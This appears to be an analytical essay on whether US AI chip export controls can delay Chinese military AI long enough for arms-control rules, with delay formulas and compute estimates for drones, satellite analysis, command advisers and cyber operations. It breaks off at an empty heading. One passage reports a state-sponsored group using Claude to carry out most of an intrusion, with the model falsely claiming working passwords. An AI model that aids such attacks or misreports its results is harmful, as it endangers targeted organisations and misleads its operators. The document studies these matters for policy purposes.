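# Restricting AI chips to buy time for rules on military AI

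## Where the argument comes from and the terms it uses

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. Most defenders of the limits want to keep China's armed forces behind America's. A less familiar defence treats the limits as a form of arms control. It holds that a military that cannot buy the chips will take longer to build weapons that rely on AI, and that governments can use the extra time to agree on rules for such weapons. Unlike the usual defence, this one gives the limits a purpose with an end point.

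David Sanger, who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times, reported this reasoning in May 2023, in an article The Japan Times also carried. He wrote that President Biden had presented the restrictions partly as a way to restore the competitiveness of American industry, while the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". The idea, as he described it, was that without the chips the Chinese military might slow its work on AI-driven weapons, which would give the White House and the rest of the world time to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons. This is a reporter's account of officials' thinking, which he attributes to the two institutions rather than to any person and hedges with "the theory goes". In its own statements at the time, the government gave other reasons.

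### What officials gave as their reasons

The controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) focuses on what China was already doing with advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS listed faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Its background to the rule does not mention a pause for negotiation. BIS promised to replace its own control with a multilateral one if an export-control regime adopted it, but that would be an agreement among sellers about what to withhold. It also told exporters to expect a refusal for most licence applications because buyers might use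 the chips against American interests, a test that does not depend on any agreement China might sign.

Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described the administration's technology strategy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He gave up the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, and said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could hurt an adversary and in time weaken its forces. The speech does not mention arms control. The rules of the road he described for new technology were ones that the United States would shape with the European Union, partly through technical standards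 bodies.

This silence is weaker evidence against Sanger than it looks. BIS has to justify a control on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and a government that hopes to negotiate later has little reason to announce the plan in a regulation. Some of the people involved had also worked on arms control. Chris McGuire, who held the China technology portfolio at the National Security Council, had earlier worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia, as he confirmed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. His career makes the second agenda more believable, though it doesn't show that the agenda shaped the rule.

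A related argument did appear in public, at a July 2023 panel that Sanger chaired on whether treaties can still limit new weapons. The transcript is the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023). Anja Manuel, the forum's executive director, said that the United States was ahead in AI and should therefore propose limits, as it had proposed partial UN control of nuclear technology in 1946. She granted that the first real nuclear arms control treaty came only in 1963. Manuel started from the lead the United States already had, and did not present chip controls as a way to get or keep one.

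Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the same panel that for new technologies she expected norms and guidelines on responsible behaviour more than traditional treaties, in part because governments do not yet know how to verify a treaty on AI. So "rules" can mean anything from a voluntary declaration to a binding ban with inspections, and how much time states need depends heavily on which they want. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, examined the features that make military AI hard to control and proposed steps that would give a later agreement a better chance.

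*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, traces the idea of controlling the hardware to a separate origin in "compute governance", the proposal that governments can steer AI by restricting the machines it runs on. Researchers worried about AI safety popularised the proposal, and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, identified computing power as a key factor. According to the essay, these researchers at first feared misuse by anyone, and the focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, as Washington adopted the language of "choke points".

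### Compute, and how an export threshold works

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. To train a model, a developer repeatedly passes data through it and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or find a vehicle in a photograph. Both training and inference consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do far more efficiently than ordinary processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the de facto standard for both.

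Training a large model can take thousands of chips, while inference often needs only a few. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, has a theoretical peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or some 8.5 × 10^19 a day. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about twelve days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak. A military that runs somebody else's model may therefore need far fewer chips than one that trains its own.

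An export threshold is a level of chip performance above which a seller needs a licence to ship to certain countries. A restricted chip, in what follows, is an AI chip above that level. BIS measures the level by total processing performance (TPP), for which Del Sozzo and colleagues give this formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × b

MAC TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the operation. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually quote speeds that already count both, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP. It ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

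In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The restriction applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a speed that matters when thousands of chips work on one model. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were close copies of its banned A100 and H100 with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended that exemption by dropping the condition on data exchange. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from a larger number of small chips.

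| Rule | Chips it covers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and data exchange of 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7. This puts it in the upper tier, where a seller to China should expect to be refused a licence. A chip with the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and falls in neither tier. For data-centre chips in the lower tier, the seller could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence, and BIS had 25 days to object. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries,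 because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which was meant to keep Chinese companies from getting restricted chips anywhere in the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May and never enforced it. The U.S. government then licensed sales of two Nvidia chips to China, the H20 and the more powerful H200, in 2025 and 2026.

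A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. They calculate that the strongest chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the strongest one Nvidia could export under the thresholds of early 2025, and that the ratio falls to 3.54 once the H200 is on sale. These ratios compare single chips, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. They also assume that the controls work and that no other supplier fills the gap. A 23-fold gap in hardware does not show how many months the controls would delay a weapon.

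BIS sets its controls by chip and by country, and mostly not by customer. In 2022 it justified this by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry and so makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. The Cairo Review objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Either way, the controls can slow China's armed forces only by slowing everyone else in the country too.

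### Four classes of military AI

"Military AI" covers autonomous weapons, targeting and intelligence analysis, decision support, and cyber operations. These systems have little in common, and a chip shortage will affect some more than others.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Nation's *When AI and Robotics Combine* describes armed forces that are combining AI software with drone ships, planes and tanks to build such weapons. Weapons with some of this independence are already in service, such as the Phalanx, a gun system that protects ships. At Aspen, the former defence secretary Mark Esper said that for a system like the Phalanx he would accept a person "on the loop", who supervises the system, instead of one "in the loop", who approves each attack.

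Targeting and intelligence analysis means searching data for things worth attacking or watching. Israeli forces in Gaza have relied on a system called Gospel, which reportedly analyzes data from satellites, radars and drones. It can suggest 200 targets in about ten days, some 50 times faster than human analysts, according to The Week's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping military strategy and weaponry*. The distinction between this kind of system and an autonomous weapon depends partly on procedure. If an army sent such a list directly to a weapon, without a person approving the strike, much the same software would be classed as an autonomous weapon.

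Decision support helps commanders understand a battle, compare plans and move supplies. Cyber operations use AI to find and exploit flaws in an opponent's computers, or to defend one's own. Manuel warned the Aspen audience that generative models can write malicious code and noted that they also help defenders.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, battlefield awareness and decision making, and cyber attacks, which fit this division fairly well. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which show attempts to adopt AI in similar areas: command and control, communications, cyber and intelligence. Surveillance of civilians and the simulation of nuclear weapons, both prominent in the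 reasons BIS gave in 2022, fall outside the four classes, and rules on military AI would probably not cover them.

### Four aims for the same controls

Buying time for rules is easy to confuse with other aims of chip controls. Sullivan's speech is about keeping a lead, where success means as wide a gap as possible between the two countries and the work has no end date. People with this aim also talk about time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* calls buying time the core of American policy, but the time is for rebuilding chip production at home, organising allies and strengthening Taiwan's defences before China can invade, none of which requires Beijing's agreement.

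A government might instead want to deny a capability permanently. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the host, questioning a former White House technology official, recalled that part of the original case for the controls was that chips could contribute directly to the Chinese military's capabilities. If that is the concern, a delay is at best a partial success, and the controls should last as long as the danger does. BIS wrote in 2023 of "preventing or limiting" advanced weapons, which leaves open how much it expected the controls to achieve.

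Washington can also use chip controls in bargaining by offering to lift them, which someone who believes in permanent denial would refuse to do. An essay in the Cairo Review quotes a harder version, in which the United States and its partners isolate their adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. The essay expects this to fail and argues that the controls themselves stand in the way of any agreement on AI safety, since no set of limits can work without China.

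Buying time for rules requires more than any of these. The delay has to be long enough, governments have to negotiate during it, and China needs a reason to sign while the restrictions are in place. Gaining a lead requires only the delay, so if the controls held back a Chinese targeting system by two years and nobody negotiated in that time, they would produce a two-year lead but no rules.

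## The argument in five premises, and how to calculate a delay

The claim that chip controls can buy time for rules on military AI depends on five premises:

1. The weapons that worry governments need restricted chips.
2. The United States and its partners can keep those chips from the military they want to slow down.
3. Without the chips, that military gets the weapons later, and the delay is long enough to matter.
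4. Governments use the delay to negotiate, and they reach an agreement.
5. The rules still hold once the delay is over.

If all five premises are true, the controls lead to lasting rules. If any one is false, states might still agree on rules, but the controls would not be the reason. Even if each premise is likely, all five together may be unlikely. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances, and most of the premises can be partly true, so the calculation is only a reason for caution.

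If one premise fails, the argument usually still supports a weaker conclusion. If the weapons do not need restricted chips, the controls would not affect them, but might still slow the surveillance and the nuclear simulations that BIS named in 2022. If the weapons do need the chips but China gets them anyway, the controls still make the chips more expensive and slower to arrive. If China cannot get the chips but the delay lasts only a few months, governments might manage a joint statement or a hotline between commanders, though hardly a treaty with inspections.

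If governments gain time but do not negotiate, the country that imposed the controls still has its lead and can use the time on its own. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, write that governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting access to compute. They want governments to use that time to assess the risks and build defences, neither of which requires the other side's consent.

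Finally, the rules may collapse when the shortage ends, in which case the controls will have produced only a few years of restraint. This could easily happen. A state may sign a ban mainly because it cannot yet build the weapon, and that reason disappears once it can.

### Lag and delay

A lag is how far one country trails another at a given moment. A delay is how much later a country reaches a capability than it would have without the controls. Suppose American forces get a new targeting system in January 2028 and China, under the controls, gets one in November. Without the controls, China would have had one in April. China's lag is ten months, but the delay is only seven, because China would have been three months behind anyway.

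An observer can estimate a lag by comparing the dates on which two countries produced similar systems. The delay is harder to estimate because it depends on a guess about when China would have produced its system without the controls, which is April in the example. A long lag is poor evidence that the controls work. China might trail by ten months because its companies started late or had less money, in which case the delay is zero. A country that would have been ahead can also be delayed a long time and show no lag.

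### Two windows

The governance window is the period in which states can still agree on rules that work. It can close in two ways, and the controls affect each differently.

One event that can close the window for making rules is a state fielding the weapon. Rules are still possible after that, as the nuclear treaties show, but armed forces then have to give up something they own and have trained with. Chip controls on China delay only Chinese forces. American forces can buy all the chips they can afford, and if they field the weapon first, the controls have not delayed its arrival. To keep the window open, the United States would have to hold back as well, which the five premises do not require.

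The second problem is that chips and efficient methods spread so far that nobody can check who is complying. Barnett (2026) discusses this problem at length in *The Closing Window*. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. He writes about restraining advanced AI in general, including systems that might threaten human survival, and does not discuss rules for weapons as such.

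He starts from a possible agreement. Under it, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict some research and let rivals verify all of it. He then lists fifteen developments, which he calls "pathways", that would make the agreement harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

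| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | States lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself | | |
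| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The hardware group is about finding the chips. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, and states might refuse to open the military data centres that hold some of the others. The limits on training fail if a developer can split a forbidden run among clusters too small to monitor, or if better methods bring the run below the legal limit. The third group is the hardest to repair because a model is a file that anyone can copy and run on a few chips. Barnett writes that no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. In the political group, the technical means still exist but governments will not use them, for instance because two governments are at war.

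Much of this also applies to weapons. The one large difference is that Barnett's agreement lets states keep running the models they already have, whereas a rule on autonomous weapons would have to govern the use of a finished model on a few chips inside a drone or missile. Inspectors who count chips in data centres would learn little about such use. His window is therefore a better guide to rules on developing large models for intelligence or cyber operations than to rules on what a weapon may do by itself.

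Barnett also admits that there are no clear "points of no return", and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, which is sensible if acting early has few downsides. But without a known threshold, nobody can say how much of this window a given delay would use up.

Chip controls can help or harm Barnett's agreement. He wants governments to enforce them more strictly, because untraceable chips would undo the agreement. But buyers who evade the controls end up with untraceable chips, whereas a legal sale would have left a record. And if the controls push China to build a larger chip industry of its own, inspectors will have more factories to watch.

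### From a gap in compute to a delay

A shortage of chips can only postpone a capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling, because chips get cheaper and methods get better. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more people can reach it, which the paper calls the "access effect". There is also a "performance effect", in which a given sum of money buys better performance each year, and this helps the richest developers too.

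Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X". A company with a huge budget reaches it first, a middling company later and an individual last. By then the first company has something better, so it can stay ahead indefinitely even though everyone else eventually gets X. This is reassuring for a government that wants a permanent lead, but one that fears X itself has only the interval between the first developer reaching it and the next, which their 2025 version calls the "critical period".

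Calculating how many months a chip shortage would delay a developer requires a measure that combines chips and methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes "effective compute" as training compute multiplied by the gain from better software and data. If a new method halves the compute that a model needs, a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute.

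Let the frontier, meaning the best-equipped developers, have effective compute E today, and let this grow by a factor of g each year. After t years the frontier has E × g^t, and a state with 1/k of that has E × g^t / k. The state reaches today's frontier level, E, when g^t = k. Solving for t gives the lag:

lag = ln k / ln g years

If the controls raise k from k₀ to k₁, the delay is the difference between the two lags:

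delay = ln(k₁ / k₀) / ln g years

One factor in g is the growth in training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, puts this at about fivefold a year for the largest models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a fairly close older figure of 350 million times over 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a common but disputed estimate, then g = 5 × 3 = 15.

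Suppose, for illustration, that China would have half the frontier's effective compute without controls and has a tenth of it with them. The controls then raise k from 2 to 10, which gives a delay of ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months. If smuggled and rented chips bring k back down to 5, the delay falls to about 4 months.

| Frontier's advantage, k | Lag at g = 15 | Delay, if k would otherwise be 2 |
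|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | none |
| 5 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 50 | 17 months | 14 months |
| 450 | 27 months | 24 months |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the compute shortage, so long delays require very large shortages. To double the delay from 7 months to 14, the controls have to make the shortage five times worse. For a delay of two years, they have to hold China to 1/450 of the frontier's effective compute. Two years is little time for a treaty, judging by nuclear weapons, where 17 years passed between the first American proposal and the first real treaty.

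The formula also converts Del Sozzo and colleagues' chip ratios into months. If China could not make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and if nothing else separated the two countries, the 23.6-fold gap of early 2025 would mean a lag of about 14 months. The 3.54-fold gap with the H200 on sale would mean a lag of under 6 months. China can use more chips, so the true effect should be smaller.

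The delays in the table would all be shorter if AI advanced faster. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, g is 50 and the 7-month delay falls to 5 months. Controls of the same strength therefore cause the shortest delay when AI is advancing fastest, which is probably when governments most want a delay.

### A weapon that needs a fixed amount of compute

So far China's chips have multiplied as fast as everyone else's, only from a lower base. A severe control might stop its stock from growing at all, and then only better methods would bring a weapon within reach. Say that training the weapon's model takes R operations today, that the state can afford C, and that methods improve by a factor of a each year. After t years the weapon takes R / a^t operations, and the state can build it when this has fallen to C:

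wait = ln(R / C) / ln a years

A state with a tenth of the compute it needs waits about 2.1 years if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, 10 months if the factor is 16 and 7 months if it is 60. The whole wait counts as a delay only if the state would have had enough compute from the start without the restrictions. If it would have had only half of what it needed, part of the wait would have happened anyway.

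| Yearly improvement in methods | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Delay, if the state would otherwise have had half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Any growth in the state's own stock of chips shortens the wait further. If the state doubles its compute every year, through domestic production or smuggling, the 25 months in the first row fall to 15.

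If C is already larger than R, there is no delay. Pilz and colleagues give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a specialised model that took little compute. Its developers trained it with about 10^20 operations, which a single H100 running at its theoretical peak could perform in little more than a day. Export controls will not hold back a weapon whose software takes so little compute to train.

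The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long states can verify an agreement. Suppose inspectors can find every cluster of chips except those with less than a thousandth of the compute that a forbidden training run currently takes. A state could hide such a run after 6.3 years if training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, after 2.5 years if they become 16 times as efficient, and after 1.7 years if they become 60 times as efficient. Chip controls do little to slow this, because methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Hidden training therefore gets easier during any time governments gain before China fields a weapon.

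### How fast methods improve

All these dates depend on how fast methods improve, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out the later stages, in which developers train the model to reason or follow instructions, and where much recent progress has taken place.

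The figures of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, its author found the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. It fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines gave factors from 2 to about 30,000 a year. The highest figure is absurd and results from fitting a line to a handful of models. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

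A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that a few wasteful models had distorted the result, including Grok 3, whose developer had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. When the author removed the suspect models, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew that objection and agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

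Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead placed 179 models on one scale of capability and used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. They attributed the rest to better methods and data. Their central estimate is 6 times a year, but the result depends so much on which Llama family they used that the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and its author warns that the guess could change from one day to the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs the same number to judge whether AI could speed up AI research without limit, and reports that estimates of it vary more than those of any other quantity in his calculation.

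Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The MIRI post measures how quickly others can match an existing capability. Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know the capability is possible and can train their own models on the output of the leader's, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, for 3 per cent of the compute. The lower estimates suit g, which describes the frontier. The higher ones are probably right for a military that wants a weapon its rival already has, which makes the 7-month delay at 10 to 20 times a year more plausible than the 18-month delay at 3 times.

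### What breaks the formulas

Pilz and colleagues list three simplifications in their model: each country's compute follows a steady path, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and each country can use only models it has trained itself. Most of these also apply to the formulas here.

It is doubtful that both countries benefit equally from better methods, and if the restricted country benefits less, the true delay is longer than calculated. Leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. A country that is short of chips may also gain less from the methods it does know. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the transformer behind today's language models and the older LSTM.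 The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, which takes a larger training run. They estimate that the methods invented between 2012 and 2023 made small training runs less than 100 times more efficient, while the usual estimate for the period is 22,000 times.

A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the compute it needs would wait five and a half years. A cautious official would not plan on that delay, because the experiments were tiny and, as Epoch AI points out, the conclusions about large models rest on extending the results by five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out most of the gains from better data. A national weapons programme, even one short of chips, would work at a much larger scale than the runs that showed such small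 gains.

A shortage can also slow the search for better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. If that still holds, Chinese laboratories will make fewer such advances themselves and depend more on what others publish or leak.

Assuming that a country uses only its own models can make the calculated delay too long rather than too short. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can use the model without the compute needed to train it, so the wait for whatever that model can do drops almost to zero. Theft has the same effect. The army still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train it.

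The value of a delay also depends on how useful extra performance is. Pilz and colleagues describe "performance ceilings", beyond which a better model adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress made no practical difference. If recognising a tank in a photograph is similar, a Chinese system will soon be as good as an American one, and a lag at the frontier will make no difference on the battlefield. In direct contests, however, a small advantage can decide the result. Pilz and colleagues give share trading and lawsuits as examples. A cyber attack against an AI defence seems to be the same kind of contest, so the gap between the two sides may matter more than any fixed level of performance.

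Both formulas also assume that compute is the limiting factor in fielding the weapon. But a capable model needs good data and skilled engineers as well as chips, and a weapon needs sensors, engines, tests and trained crews. Suppose a Chinese drone cannot enter service before 2030 because its engines will not be ready. If the controls delay its software by seven months, from mid-2028 to early 2029, the drone still enters service in 2030.

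## Which military systems need restricted chips

Whether a weapon needs restricted chips depends on how much hardware it takes to train its model and how much to run it. Armed forces publish almost nothing about either, so civilian systems that do similar work have to serve as a guide.

### A drone that recognises and follows its target

A drone of this kind carries an object detector, a model that finds vehicles or people in each camera image and marks where they are. Developers train it on labelled photographs. A small detector needs around 30 billion operations to search one image, and about three times as many to learn from it, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If the developers go through 100,000 photographs 300 times, the whole job takes

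30 × 10^9 × 3 × 100,000 × 300 = 2.7 × 10^18 operations.

A gaming computer that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about three days.

In flight, the drone may have to search 30 images a second, which takes 0.9 trillion operations. With 8-bit numbers, that is a TPP of 0.9 × 8, or about 7. Much of a chip's capacity goes unused, but even ten times that TPP is only 72, far below the main export threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a module for robots and drones that is smaller than a credit card, has a TPP of roughly 160. A restricted chip would also not be much use on board. An H100 can draw 700 watts, which would quickly drain a small drone's battery, and each strike would destroy a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

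The war in Ukraine has already produced such weapons. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can pick out targets by itself, runs on a Jetson Orin module mounted in a small Chinese-made computer. American rules bar all exports of such modules to Russia. If the report is right, a ban far stricter than the one on China failed to keep a cheap chip out of a Russian weapon.

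Drones that work in groups are a harder case. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a procurement request from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for a system that would command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. An earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), found a request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. A ground station, where weight and power matter less, can do the heavy computing for such a group. But the drones then depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, which is a reason to keep the detector on board and the chip small.

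### Analysis of satellite images

A detector for satellite images works much the same way but has far more to search. If China photographed a million square kilometres a day, about the area of Egypt, with pixels half a metre wide, it would collect 4 trillion pixels, or about ten million images of 640 by 640 pixels. A larger detector that uses 300 billion operations per image would need about 3 × 10^18 operations a day. One H100 could do this in under an hour at its peak speed, or in about eight hours at a tenth of that speed. A handful of chips below the threshold could also process each day's images within the day.

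Training can take more chips. Satellites also carry radar and infrared sensors, and labelled pictures of foreign warships are scarce, so developers may first train a large model on unlabelled images, which could occupy dozens or even hundreds of chips for weeks. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found a patent filing from that June in which the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering described a detector for images taken from aircraft or satellites. The university said it had trained the detector on A100s. But Landship Information Technology, which puts AI into Chinese military vehicles, claimed in a white paper that its system could rapidly identify targets in satellite images on Huawei chips. The white paper was advertising, but its claim is consistent with the estimated computing needs.

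Bresnick, who supports tighter controls, acknowledges in an essay for Perry World House that several uses of AI, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. Stricter controls would therefore not endanger China's military AI plans "across the board", he writes. He says that language models, decision support and the combination of data from many sensors do need such chips. He gives no figures for how much computing it takes to combine sensor data, and the amount probably varies a great deal. Matching a ship on radar with the same ship in a photograph takes much less than tracking everything that moves in the western Pacific.

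### A language model that advises commanders

The armed forces can leave the part of this system that takes the most computing, training the model, to someone else. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which are now restricted, for about two months to train V3, the model it published in December 2024. This took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, more than a million times as many as training the drone's detector.

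The number of chips needed to run the finished model depends on memory. V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least nine chips and in practice two servers of eight. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters fits on one or two. A headquarters with many users needs several copies, but that still takes dozens of chips rather than thousands. These chips can be in a data centre or a command post, and they don't have to be Nvidia's. According to McFaul and Bresnick, DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips for inference.

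McFaul and Bresnick found an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, summarise, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. They think such systems matter more to the PLA than to other armed forces because its leaders distrust their own officers' abilities. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and speed is little indication of the assessments' quality.

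Much of this is ordinary office work that an older model can do adequately. A better model might help forecast an enemy's next move, but forecasting also depends on intelligence about the enemy that no chip can supply.

### Cyber operations by a frontier model

To break into a well-defended computer, an attacker has to read code, guess at a weakness, write a test, look at the result and try again, sometimes for many hours. A narrow model like the drone's detector cannot do this. It takes general skill at programming and reasoning, and the developers whose models are best at these have so far relied on the largest training runs, which now take more than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At its peak speed, a single H100 could train the drone's detector in 46 minutes, but would need about 3,200 years for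 a run of that size.

A trained cyberattack model can stay in a data centre because it reaches its targets over the network, so its hardware doesn't have to be light or run on little power. An attacker who wants to search many programs for flaws at once will run many copies of the model for hours each, so using it takes a lot of hardware, as training it does. A drone has to recognise targets using only a few watts, which is possible because picking out a tank takes little computing.

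In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI developer, reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. By its estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The episode shows that a frontier model can already carry out most of an intrusion. It also shows a way around chip restrictions, since the group used a frontier model without owning the chips it ran on.

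The PLA wants such systems at home as well. McFaul and Bresnick report that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The request does not show that the PLA uses such systems in operations, and the two analysts say that public documents tell them little about China's offensive abilities.

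Some cyber work uses powerful chips without any AI. A password-cracking program tries billions of guesses that do not depend on one another, so an army can spread them over many weak chips with little drawback except higher electricity use.

### Simulation of nuclear and hypersonic weapons

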